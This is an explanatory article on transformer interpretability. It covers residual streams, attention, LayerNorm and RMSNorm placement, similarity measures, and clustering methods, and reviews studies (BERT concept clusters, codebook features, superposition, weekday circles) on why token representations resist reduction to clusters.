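# Why transformer representations are hard to reduce to clusters: residual streams, attention and layer normalisation

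## How a transformer builds a vector for each token

Almost all of today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer cuts a text into short pieces and assigns each piece a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer of the network in turn revises these vectors, until the model can predict the next piece of text from them. The film reviews "The film was superb" and "I loved that movie" share no words but mean much the same. Does the model produce nearly the same vector for both?

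If the vectors fell into groups, one per meaning, a list of those groups would describe much of the model. A person could read that list, unlike the model's several billion weights. Whether the vectors form such groups depends on how the transformer builds them. Each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it, attention copies information from one token's vector into another's, and normalisation repeatedly rescales the vectors.

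### Tokens and embeddings

Tokens are pieces of text, either common words or fragments of rarer ones. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, using a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for translation between English and German. For the film example, we can pretend that every word is one token.

The model stores one learned vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and it begins by looking up the embedding of each token in the input. Each embedding has d components, where d was 512 in the original transformer and can exceed ten thousand in large models. These vectors don't yet depend on context, so "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. "Film" and "movie" have separate embeddings, which may or may not be close together.

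A transformer also needs information about word order. Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector to each embedding, made of sine and cosine values that depend on the token's position. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how most current models instead apply a position-dependent rotation inside the attention step, so the vector entering the first layer encodes only the token's identity.

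From here on, "representation" means the model's vector for one token position at one layer. GPT-3, which has 96 layers, has 97 representations for each token, counting the embedding and the output of every layer. The four words of "The film was superb" therefore have 388 representations in total.

### Attention heads and MLPs

Each layer contains two sublayers. One is attention, the only place where information passes between token positions. The other is a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately.

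Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. Suppose a head is computing its output for position i, and call the vectors it receives $u_1, u_2, \dots$, one per position. The head multiplies these vectors by three learned matrices. The first gives a query $q_i = W_Q u_i$ for the position under computation, the second a key $k_j = W_K u_j$ for every position j that it may draw on, and the third a value $v_j = W_V u_j$ for each of the same positions. The dot product of the query with a key (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that are positive and sum to one:

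$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in the original model. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores moderate. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_h$, so longer vectors would produce larger scores. They suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where the gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights, become extremely small.

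The head then takes the weighted average of the values and multiplies it by a fourth matrix, $W_O$, which brings the result back to length d. Suppose the exponentials at "superb" are 1 for "The", 6 for "film", 1 for "was" and 2 for "superb" itself. The weights are then 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, and the head's output at "superb" carries mostly information from "film".

Vaswani and colleagues described concatenating the heads' outputs and multiplying the result by one large matrix. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed that this equals a sum of one vector from each head. They also separated the roles of each head's matrices. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions the head draws on, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies from them and in what form.

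Models that generate text add a mask, which sets the weight of every later position to zero. The representation of "film" in "The film was superb" can then depend only on "The" and "film". BERT, a Google model from 2018 that learned by filling in hidden words, has no such mask, so every position can draw on the whole sentence.

The MLP takes the vector at one position, multiplies it by a matrix that makes it longer (from 512 to 2,048 entries in the original), applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that restores the old length:

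$$\text{MLP}(u) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 u + b_1) + b_2$$

Originally, σ replaced negative entries with zero. Many current models use gated variants, which multiply two such intermediate vectors together, but the input and output have the same form.

### One layer as two additions

Neither sublayer overwrites the vector it works on. Write x for the representation of a token as it enters a layer, and Norm for a rescaling step defined below. In the arrangement that most current models use, the layer performs two updates:

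$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attn}(\text{Norm}(x))$$
$$x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(x))$$

The notation hides one thing: Attn at a given position also takes in the normalised vectors of the other positions that the mask allows. The "x +" in each line is a residual connection. Because every layer has the same form, one can substitute each line into the next. After L layers the vector at a position is

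$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( a_\ell + m_\ell \right)$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding, $a_\ell$ is what the attention heads of layer ℓ added at this position, and $m_\ell$ is what its MLP added. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream, and they speak of components that "read" from it and "write" to it. In GPT-3 the final vector at any position is a sum of 193 terms, namely the embedding and two writes from each of 96 layers, and every attention term splits further into one term per head.

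The sum is exact, but its terms are not independent. The MLP in layer 40, for example, computes its output from the sum of all earlier terms, so a different embedding would change most of the later terms.

After the last layer, the model normalises $x_L$ once more and takes the dot product of the result with an output vector for each item in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. In GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, the output vectors are the token embeddings themselves, as *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) explains.

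Researchers who study the inner workings of these models often leave Norm out of the equations. Dar and colleagues do this, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), does too. They rely on an argument from Elhage and colleagues that, for any one input, a normalisation step amounts to a fixed linear operation and a single scaling factor, and that one can fold the linear part into the neighbouring matrices. This works well for tracing how one input leads to one output, but less well for comparing vectors from different inputs, because the scaling factor differs from one vector to the next.

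### The two kinds of normalisation

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed the original method, LayerNorm, to speed up training. For a vector v with d entries it computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of those entries, and returns

$$\text{LayerNorm}(v) = \gamma \odot \frac{v - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_k v_k, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k (v_k - \mu)^2}$$

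The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The scale γ and the shift β are learned vectors, and a given normalisation step applies the same γ and β to every token. Each token's mean and standard deviation come from its own vector alone. Layer normalisation was designed to work this way, unlike an older technique, batch normalisation, which computed its statistics from many training examples at once.

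Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean contributed little and cost time. Their RMSNorm drops it, along with the shift:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(v) = \gamma \odot \frac{v}{\text{RMS}(v)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(v) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k v_k^2}$$

For v = (2, 4, 6, 8), with γ = 1 and β = 0, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so LayerNorm returns roughly (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). The root mean square is about 5.48, so RMSNorm returns roughly (0.37, 0.73, 1.10, 1.46). Doubling every entry of v would change neither result. The two methods give the same result for any vector whose entries average zero. Most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, according to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), which names the LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

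### Where the normalisation sits

The original transformer used post-norm, which normalises after each addition, so that x became Norm(x + Attn(x)) and then Norm(x + MLP(x)). In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared this with pre-norm, the arrangement described above, which normalises only the input to each sublayer. They traced the difficulty of training post-norm models to large gradients near the output at the start of training. Pre-norm has since become the default.

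For the running sum the placement makes a real difference. In a pre-norm model nothing ever rescales the residual stream itself; the sublayers work on a normalised copy. In a post-norm model every normalisation acts on the whole total. Leave the mean and the learned parameters aside, and suppose that the first normalisation in a layer divides by $s_1$ and the second by $s_2$. An embedding $x_0$, an attention write a and an MLP write m then combine to

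$$\frac{x_0 + a}{s_1 s_2} + \frac{m}{s_2}$$

and the next layer divides all of it again. The contributions are still present, but their proportions depend on every normalisation that came after them.

BERT is post-norm. So is ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT that reuses one set of weights in all its layers. GPT-2 is pre-norm. (Xiong and colleagues list it among the post-norm models in their introduction, but OpenAI's released code normalises the input to each sublayer.) There are newer placements too. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes one that normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer, and *LayerRoPE* (2026) sorts a number of open models by placement. With F for either sublayer:

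| Placement | Update | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | x ← Norm(x + F(x)) | original transformer, BERT, ALBERT |
| Pre-norm | x ← x + F(Norm(x)) | GPT-2, GPT-3, Llama 3, Mistral 7B, Qwen3, GPT-OSS |
| Input and output | x ← x + Norm(F(Norm(x))) | Gemma 2, GLM-4 |
| Output only | x ← x + Norm(F(x)) | OLMo 2 |

The names for these placements are not settled. *LayerRoPE* uses "Post-Norm" for OLMo 2's output-only placement, which behaves quite differently from BERT's. In OLMo 2 the addition comes last, so the residual stream remains a plain sum, as in every row of the table except the first.

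A few recent models depart from the plain sum in another way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes hyper-connections, which widen the residual stream from one vector per token to several. In each layer, a matrix mixes these vectors before the layer's new output is added. To get a single vector for a token from such a model, a researcher must also choose one of them or a way to combine them.

### Measuring whether two vectors are close

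Three measures recur in the research. The dot product, which attention uses for its scores, is $a \cdot b = \sum_k a_k b_k$. Cosine similarity divides it by the lengths of both vectors:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. Euclidean distance, $\lVert a - b \rVert$, is the straight-line distance between the points $a$ and $b$.

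Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can disagree about which vector is nearest, even in two dimensions. Let a = (3, 4), b = (6, 8) and c = (4, 3). The vector b points the same way as a but is twice as long, so their cosine similarity is 1 and their Euclidean distance is 5. The vector c has the same length as a but a slightly different direction, so its cosine similarity with a is 0.96 and its distance from a is only about 1.41. The nearest neighbour of a is therefore b by cosine similarity and c by Euclidean distance. The two measures rank neighbours identically when all vectors have length 1, because the squared distance between two such vectors u and v is $2 - 2\cos(u, v)$. Representations taken from the residual stream of a pre-norm model have no fixed length, so the choice of measure can change which neighbour is nearest.

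### One vector for a whole sentence

The question about the two reviews concerned sentences, but a transformer produces vectors for tokens, so someone has to choose a vector to represent each sentence. The usual options are the last token's vector and the average of all the token vectors, in both cases at a chosen layer.

In a model with a causal mask, the main argument for using the last position is that only it can draw on the whole text. But its residual stream starts from the embedding of the last word, and what the layers add serves to predict the next word. The stream starts from the adjective "superb" in the first review and the noun "movie" in the second. If a full stop were added to each review, both streams would start from the same embedding, and the two vectors might well move closer together even though the meanings had not changed.

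Averaging avoids this dependence on a single word but includes vectors computed from only part of the sentence. In "The film was superb", the opinion word comes fourth, so under a mask only one of the four vectors can reflect it. In "I loved that movie", it comes second, so three of the four can. The two averages would therefore differ because of word order even if the model treated "superb" and "loved" as equivalent. BERT has no mask, so it does not have this problem.

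## What it means to reduce representations to clusters

Two researchers can disagree about whether a transformer's representations cluster and both be right if they mean different vectors or make claims of different strength.

### Which vectors

One possible set to cluster is the vectors for the tokens of a single prompt at a single layer. "The film was superb" gives four vectors, and a long document gives thousands. Mathematical work on attention mostly concerns this kind of set. It describes "metastable" clusters of tokens, which stay together over many layers but need not recur in any other text.

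One can also collect the vectors for a single word across many contexts, such as every "bank" in a million web pages. These vectors all start from the same embedding, so they differ almost entirely because of the surrounding text, and clusters would correspond to senses or uses of the word.

Or one can take whole prompts across a corpus, with one vector per film review, and look for clusters by topic or opinion.

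Evidence about one of these sets is weak evidence about the others. In an extreme case, all the tokens of a prompt could have nearly the same vector and so form a tight cluster, while that vector varied smoothly from prompt to prompt and formed no clusters across the corpus. Some studies also pool tokens of many different words, in which case a cluster may contain only occurrences of one word.

### Existence, prediction and replacement

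For any of these sets, a claim about clusters can mean one of three things:

- Existence: the vectors form groups with sparse space between them.
- Prediction: the cluster a vector belongs to indicates what the text means, for example whether a review is favourable.
- Replacement: one can swap each vector for the average of its cluster, the centroid, and the model behaves as before.

Clustering reduces a model's representations only if each one can be replaced by its cluster's centroid without losing anything that the later layers use. Otherwise, the clusters are an incomplete summary.

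To test replacement, a researcher runs the model up to a chosen layer, overwrites each vector with its centroid, runs the remaining layers, and compares the next-token probabilities with those of an undisturbed run. Replacement succeeds by degrees, and trivially when there are as many centroids as vectors, so anyone claiming that it works should report both the number of centroids and how much the output changes. The test isn't possible for a prompt vector made by averaging over tokens, because no later layer takes that average as its input.

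A small example shows how replacement can fail when the other two claims hold. Take the phrases "The brilliant film", "The brilliant films", "The dreadful film" and "The dreadful films", and imagine a model whose vector at the last word has only two entries. The first is 10 for praise and −10 for criticism. The second is 1 for singular and −1 for plural, and a later layer uses its sign to choose between "was" and "were". The four vectors are then

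$$(10, 1), \quad (10, -1), \quad (-10, 1), \quad (-10, -1)$$

The vectors form two tight groups far apart, and the group predicts the reviewer's opinion perfectly. The centroids, (10, 0) and (−10, 0), account for 99% of the variance. But replacing each vector with its centroid sets the second entry to zero, which leaves the model no basis for choosing between "was" and "were". Four centroids would fix this, but each further independent property of this kind would double the number of centroids needed.

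### How k-means and HDBSCAN work

In k-means, the user chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm picks k starting centroids, often from among the vectors themselves. It assigns every vector to the nearest centroid by Euclidean distance, moves each centroid to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between vectors and their centroids,

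$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - c(x_i) \rVert^2$$

where $c(x_i)$ is the centroid assigned to $x_i$. The procedure therefore always stops, though sometimes at a poor solution, which is why people usually run it from several starting points.

K-means does not check for gaps between groups. If a thousand points are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, k-means with four clusters returns the four quarters of the line, with centroids near 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Two neighbouring points on either side of 0.25 get different labels, although nothing separates them. The four clusters still account for about 94% of the variance, so a high figure is not strong evidence that the data has separate groups.

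Density-based methods look for the gaps. The best-known recent one, HDBSCAN, works roughly as follows:

1. For each vector, find the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour, where the user sets m. This "core distance" is small in crowded areas.
2. Redefine the distance between any two vectors as the largest of three numbers: their actual distance and their two core distances. Isolated vectors thereby move further from everything else.
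3. Join all the vectors into a tree with the smallest possible total of these distances, then cut its links from longest to shortest, so that the data break into ever smaller groups.
4. If a cut sheds fewer vectors than a chosen minimum, treat them as strays and not as a new cluster. Of the groups that remain, keep those that survive over the widest range of densities.
5. Label every vector outside these groups "noise".

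On the evenly spread line, HDBSCAN would typically label every point as noise. But it can label chance clumps in a small sample as clusters. In thousands of dimensions, distances between points tend to become similar, so density is hard to estimate, and a large share of noise may mean only that there were too few vectors. A vector labelled as noise has no centroid, so a result with much noise leaves much of the model undescribed.

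### Clusters in BERT

The fullest early attempt to describe a language model by its clusters was *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, by Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022). They grouped the representations of about 210,000 word occurrences from news articles, separately at each layer. The method starts with every vector as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variance within clusters. They stopped at 1,000 clusters, a number they set by hand after two standard ways of choosing it gave unreliable results. Like k-means, this method returns as many clusters as the user requests, whatever the data look like.

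Three annotators then examined 279 clusters from the last layer and judged 243 of them (87%) meaningful. Some were finer than any grammatical category. For example, BERT's vectors for decimal numbers split into percentages and sums of money. But only 30% of the 1,000 clusters matched a single part-of-speech tag for at least 90% of their words.

Clusters can predict a label better when the model has to output that label. According to *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024), between 67% and 95% of last-layer clusters in four models contained only positive or only negative sentences. The models classified sentiment, so one would expect their last layer to separate the two classes.

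Dalvi and colleagues first tried to assign new words to their existing clusters of BERT representations by finding the nearest centroid. This was inaccurate because the clusters were irregular in shape, so they trained a classifier instead. They did not test replacing representations in BERT with centroids, but if a centroid is a poor guide even to which words belong to its cluster, it's unlikely to be a good substitute for their representations. Their sample also excluded function words such as "the" and "of", along with any word that occurred only once or more than ten times.

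### What codebooks cost

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, came closer to a test of replacement by making a model work with a finite list of vectors. At the output of an attention head or an MLP, they compared the activation with a set of learned vectors, called codes (10,000 of them by default), and replaced it with the sum of the k most similar ones. They then trained the whole network further so that its weights could adapt. Their larger model had 24 layers and 410 million parameters, and they measured how often it predicted the next token of Wikipedia text correctly:

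| Model | Codebooks | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410M | none | 50.5% |
| 410M | every attention head, k = 8 | 46.7% |
| 410M | every attention head, k = 64 | 48.4% |
| 410M | every MLP, k = 100 | 42.5% |
| 410M | every MLP, split into 16 parts, k = 64 each | 48.5% |
| 160M | none | 46.8% |

Using eight codes per head thus lowered accuracy by nearly four percentage points, about as much as switching to a model less than half the size. The loss was modest only because Tamkin and colleagues also trained the network's original weights. When they froze those weights and trained only the codes, accuracy fell to 31%, and it fell to 28% when they trained the codes only to reconstruct the activations.

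Even the adapted network is far from a list of clusters. Each head uses eight codes out of 10,000, which allows about $2^{91}$ combinations. The codebooks also apply before the heads' outputs are added to the residual stream, so the stream is still a sum of codes from many heads and layers.

In a smaller experiment, Tamkin and colleagues did allow only one code at a time at each head and MLP. They trained a four-layer model on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, each of which can lead to ten others. Individual codes identified particular states with 97% precision on average, but when the model generated sequences, the share of valid moves between states fell from 97% to 64%. It recovered to 96% with 128 codes at a time. Codes that predicted the state well were not enough to preserve the model's behaviour, as with "was" and "were".

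### Rival descriptions

Adding codes together is already a departure from clusters, since a vector no longer belongs to just one group. Interpretability researchers use several other descriptions, which differ in what they record about each vector x:

| Description | Form | Recorded for each vector |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | $x \approx c_k$ | one label |
| Direction | $s = v \cdot x$ | one number per direction |
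| Sparse autoencoder | $x \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$, with few $f_i$ above zero | a few labels, each with a strength |
| Manifold | $x \approx g(t)$ | a position t on a curve or surface |
| Region | $x \approx \mu_k + W_k z$ | one label and a few coordinates |

A direction is a line through activation space along which the model is thought to encode one feature, such as how favourable a text is. The dot product of an activation with that direction gives a score, but high and low scores need not form separate groups. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) used labelled photographs to compare tokens that belonged to a concept with tokens that did not. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the concept's tokens scored higher than 98% of the others. The direction therefore carries some information about the concept, but the scores of most of the concept's tokens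 overlap with those of other tokens.

A model can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap only slightly, an idea known as superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give the standard objective, which for one vector is to minimise

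$$\lVert x - D f \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0, \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(E x)$$

The columns of D are the directions $d_i$, E is a second learned matrix, ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and $\lVert f \rVert_0$ counts the nonzero entries of f. In practice, a smoother penalty replaces the count. If only one entry could be active, always at the same strength, an SAE would amount to a list of clusters. For the four film phrases, clustering needs a centroid for every combination of opinion and number, whereas a sum of directions can represent the two properties separately.

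In practice, researchers use the word "cluster" more loosely. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations within each sentence of a model's reasoning and trained SAEs with only 5 to 50 directions on the averages. They called the results clusters, even though they assumed that a sentence could belong to up to three categories at once.

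A manifold is a curved, continuous surface of low dimension on which the representations lie. A region is a cluster that has, besides its centroid $\mu_k$, a few local directions, the columns of $W_k$, along which its members vary. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fit such regions with a statistical model called a mixture of factor analysers, using ten local directions per region. Some of their regions are narrow, such as one for the token "National", and others cover a theme such as film genres. Discarding the coordinates $z$ along the local directions and keeping only $\mu_k$ turns a region back into a cluster.

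### Weekdays, counts and words with two senses

The days of the week seem ideal for clusters because there are exactly seven. Engels and colleagues found that several models represent the days in calendar order around a circle. They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and edited the vector at the weekday token, setting its position on the circle to that of another day and replacing the rest of the vector with its average over all the problems. In early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as copying in the whole vector from a prompt about that day, so seven positions were nearly enough for this narrow task.

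Researchers disagree about whether the arcs between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues saw "very late on Monday" shift slightly towards Tuesday and took this as a sign that the model represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but of at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. Moving a weekday's vector halfway to the next day along the circle changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours.

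That is evidence for seven discrete states rather than a ring, but it doesn't justify replacing each vector with the centroid of its cluster. Gupta and colleagues also moved the vector the same distance off the circle, along the direction that separates "late" from "early", and the predicted hour shifted by one to two hours. A list of seven centroids would keep the day but lose the time of day, which the model also uses. In excerpts from web pages, the vectors for one weekday scattered around their average by 0.65 of the circle's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. The scatter fell to 0.23, making the clusters distinct, only after Gupta and colleagues removed the effect of context by running each excerpt with all seven days in turn and subtracting the average of the results.

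Clusters are less suited to quantities such as counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. They found that it represents the number of characters so far in the line on low-dimensional curved manifolds. Clustering such a curve divides it into segments, like cutting a line into quarters. If the width is 80 characters and the curve is divided into eight clusters of ten counts each, 72 and 78 have the same centroid, even though a space and a six-letter word still fit after 72 characters but not after 78. Eighty clusters, one for each count, would remove this error, but a single coordinate along the curve describes the same points more briefly.

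A word with two senses is the easiest case. If the vectors for "bank" separate into rivers and finance, existence and prediction both hold, and BERT's split between percentages and money is a close real example. Replacement is harder, because the vector for "bank" in "the bank that my sister sued" may also reflect that the bank is a defendant, that it is singular and that a verb should come soon. A centroid for all financial uses would average most of that away.

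## The residual stream adds many kinds of information into one vector

The residual connection is the usual explanation for why a single vector, such as the one for "bank", holds more than a centroid can keep. The argument has four premises:

1. Each sublayer adds its output to the residual stream and leaves the earlier contributions in place.
2. The contributions carry different variables, such as the form of the word, its position, its role in the sentence, the topic of the text and the word likely to come next.
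3. These variables vary more or less independently from one text to another.
4. No single variable accounts for most of the vector.

If all four premises hold, the vectors form a huge number of combinations, and no short list of groups can replace them. The architecture guarantees the addition in the first premise, but it doesn't guarantee that earlier contributions stay large enough to matter. That and the other three premises depend on what a model learned in training.

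### Twenty yes/no features

Suppose a representation encodes 20 yes/no features. Each feature has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and the vector is the sum of the directions whose features are "yes". Twenty directions are enough to describe every possible vector, but a list of clusters needs one centroid for each combination of features, or $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ centroids. A dataset of a million tokens would average less than one token per centroid.

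A shorter list must lose some information. For instance, 1,024 centroids could record ten of the features exactly and ignore the other ten. This would account for half of the variance, but any later layer that used an ignored feature would fail, as in the example of "was" and "were".

The calculation assumes that each feature is "yes" half of the time and that the features are independent, but language doesn't fit these assumptions. If the 20 features came in four bundles of five, and the features in each bundle always switched on and off together, only 16 combinations would occur, and 16 centroids would describe them perfectly. Correlations in real text are weaker, but they also reduce the number of common combinations.

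Clustering also works better when features are rare. If each of the 20 features is "yes" for only 5% of tokens, still independently, then about 92% of tokens have at most two "yes" features. Only 211 combinations fit that description (one with no "yes" features, 20 with one and 190 with two), so 211 centroids would cover those tokens.

The argument therefore needs many more than 20 features, and models seem to have them. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models. For the 70-million-parameter model, a typical autoencoder had 32,768 directions, of which at most 32 could be active for any one vector. That allows about $2^{362}$ different sets of 32, before counting how strongly each direction is active. Almost none of these sets can ever occur, since a corpus of ten million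 tokens contains at most ten million of them. But to use centroids, a researcher would still have to show that the sets that do occur are few or fall into groups.

### A nearest neighbour with the wrong meaning

Adding variables together also affects which vectors are close. Compare the last word of "We walked along the bank" with two other words: "riverside" in "The riverside was muddy", and the last word of "We borrowed from the bank". Call the three vectors x, y and z, and suppose that each is the sum of a meaning, a word form and a position:

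$$x = m + w + p, \qquad y = m + w' + p', \qquad z = m' + w + p$$

All six components have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The vectors x and y share only the meaning m, so their dot product is 1. Each vector has length √3, so the cosine similarity of x and y is 1/3. The vectors x and z share the word form and the position, so their cosine similarity is 2/3. The nearest neighbour of x, the riverbank, is therefore z, the bank that lends money. Vector z is also nearer by Euclidean distance, at about 1.41 from x compared with 2 for y.

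A clustering algorithm would group these vectors by word and position. But the dot product with m is 1 for x and y and 0 for z, so a later layer can still detect which words mean "riverside", even though x and y are not neighbours.

This result depends on the fourth premise. Let the meaning component have length a, and leave the other two at length 1. The similarities become

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + 2}, \qquad \cos(x, z) = \frac{2}{a^2 + 2}$$

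Once a exceeds √2, "riverside" is the nearer neighbour. At a = 3 the similarities are 0.82 and 0.18, and the vectors form clear clusters by meaning. Existence and prediction then hold, though replacement would still lose the word form and the position. A long word-form component would also produce clusters, one for each word. So a model's vectors can form clusters and still be sums, and the clusters may only show which term is longest.

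### More features than dimensions

With every feature at right angles to the others, a vector with d entries can hold at most d features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how a network can exceed this limit. They trained small networks to compress a list of n feature values, x, into a vector h with only m entries, and then to recover the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

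Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction for feature i. In the training data, each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

In one experiment, a network had to fit five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When every feature was always on, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was off 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon.

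Elhage and colleagues explain this as a balance between two terms in the training loss. If the last step is linear, with no ReLU, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i \left(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j \left(W_j \cdot W_i\right)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature i. The first sum falls as the network stores more features. The second, interference, rises when their directions overlap, and in a linear network it always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature. The ReLU changes this. When only one feature is on, the ReLU sets any negative overlap to zero at no cost, and a slightly negative b also removes small positive overlaps.

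In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is on, with strength 1, the dot products with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 and applying the ReLU leaves only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are on together, the sum of their directions points along the direction of feature 2, and the network recovers feature 2 instead. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together.

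Large models have far more dimensions than the two a pentagon occupies, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.016.

Superposition makes clustering harder because it removes the limit of d features, so the number of possible combinations can far exceed what the width of the model suggests. But it relies on sparse features, and sparsity limits how many combinations are common. Superposition also adds a little noise to every comparison, since two vectors with no feature in common can still overlap slightly.

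A network also does not store every feature it could. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes an intermediate regime in which directions overlap but the network still drops some features. In toy networks with 1,000 features, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that the length of a feature's direction was close to either 1 (stored) or 0 (not stored), and that frequent features were more likely to be stored. A real model may therefore have dropped some of the distinctions that a person would list. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about applying their results to real networks and suspected that the neat geometric shapes were partly a quirk of the toy model.

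### What the terms of a BERT vector carry

The second premise says that different contributions carry different information. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, tested something close to this in BERT by splitting each token's vector e into four terms:

$$e = i + h + f + c$$

The term i comes from the input embedding, including its position. The term h is the sum of what all the attention heads added, and f is the sum of what all the MLPs added. The term c collects the learned constants, or biases, and the means that normalisation subtracts. Because BERT is post-norm, each term also includes the effect of every normalisation that came after it. On sentences from the European Parliament, the four terms added up to BERT's actual vectors to within $10^{-7}$.

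Mickus and colleagues measured the share of a term t by taking its dot product with the whole vector e and dividing by the vector's squared length, $e \cdot t / \lVert e \rVert^2$. The four shares add up to one. The input term dominated the first layers, but its share fell to 0.045 by the last. The attention term averaged at most 0.3 at every layer, while the MLP term had 0.4 or more at most layers. The bias term made up as much as 23% of the final vector. It differs between tokens only through the normalisation statistics, so it mostly shifts all tokens in a similar direction and does little to distinguish them.

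Mickus and colleagues then trained classifiers on each term separately. One task was to recover the original word at a position where BERT's input was usually hidden. The other was to identify which sense of an ambiguous word a sentence used:

| Term | Original word | Word sense |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 15.1% | 58.1% |
| Attention | 49.3% | 66.7% |
| MLP | 53.8% | 64.6% |
| Biases | 9.7% | 57.3% |
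| All four | 55.7% | 66.0% |

The MLP term was better for recovering words and the attention term for word senses, but the differences were small. Either term alone did almost as well as the whole vector on both tasks, and always choosing a word's most frequent sense would already score 57% on the word-sense task. The results support a weak version of the second premise, in which the terms carry somewhat different information but overlap a good deal. They don't show that each term carries a single variable. That would be surprising, since f alone adds up the output of twelve MLPs.

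Attention and MLP outputs also lie in different regions. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, recorded both kinds of output in GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B before the model added them to the residual stream. In two-dimensional maps of the middle layers, attention outputs occupied one area and MLP outputs another. These groups are real, but they reflect which component produced a vector, not what the text means. We also can't use them to sort tokens, because every token's residual stream contains both kinds of output.

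The residual stream also carries information about position. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each embedding, and Ning and colleagues could still see the resulting spiral in the middle layers after averaging over many passages. The spiral appeared in every pair of the six main dimensions they plotted. Position in GPT-2 therefore takes a different value at each of 1,024 places in the text, regardless of the word there, and this independent variation multiplies the number of centroids needed. The pattern was weaker in LLaMA, which adds no position vectors. The first few positions formed a long tail, and later ones merged into a cloud.

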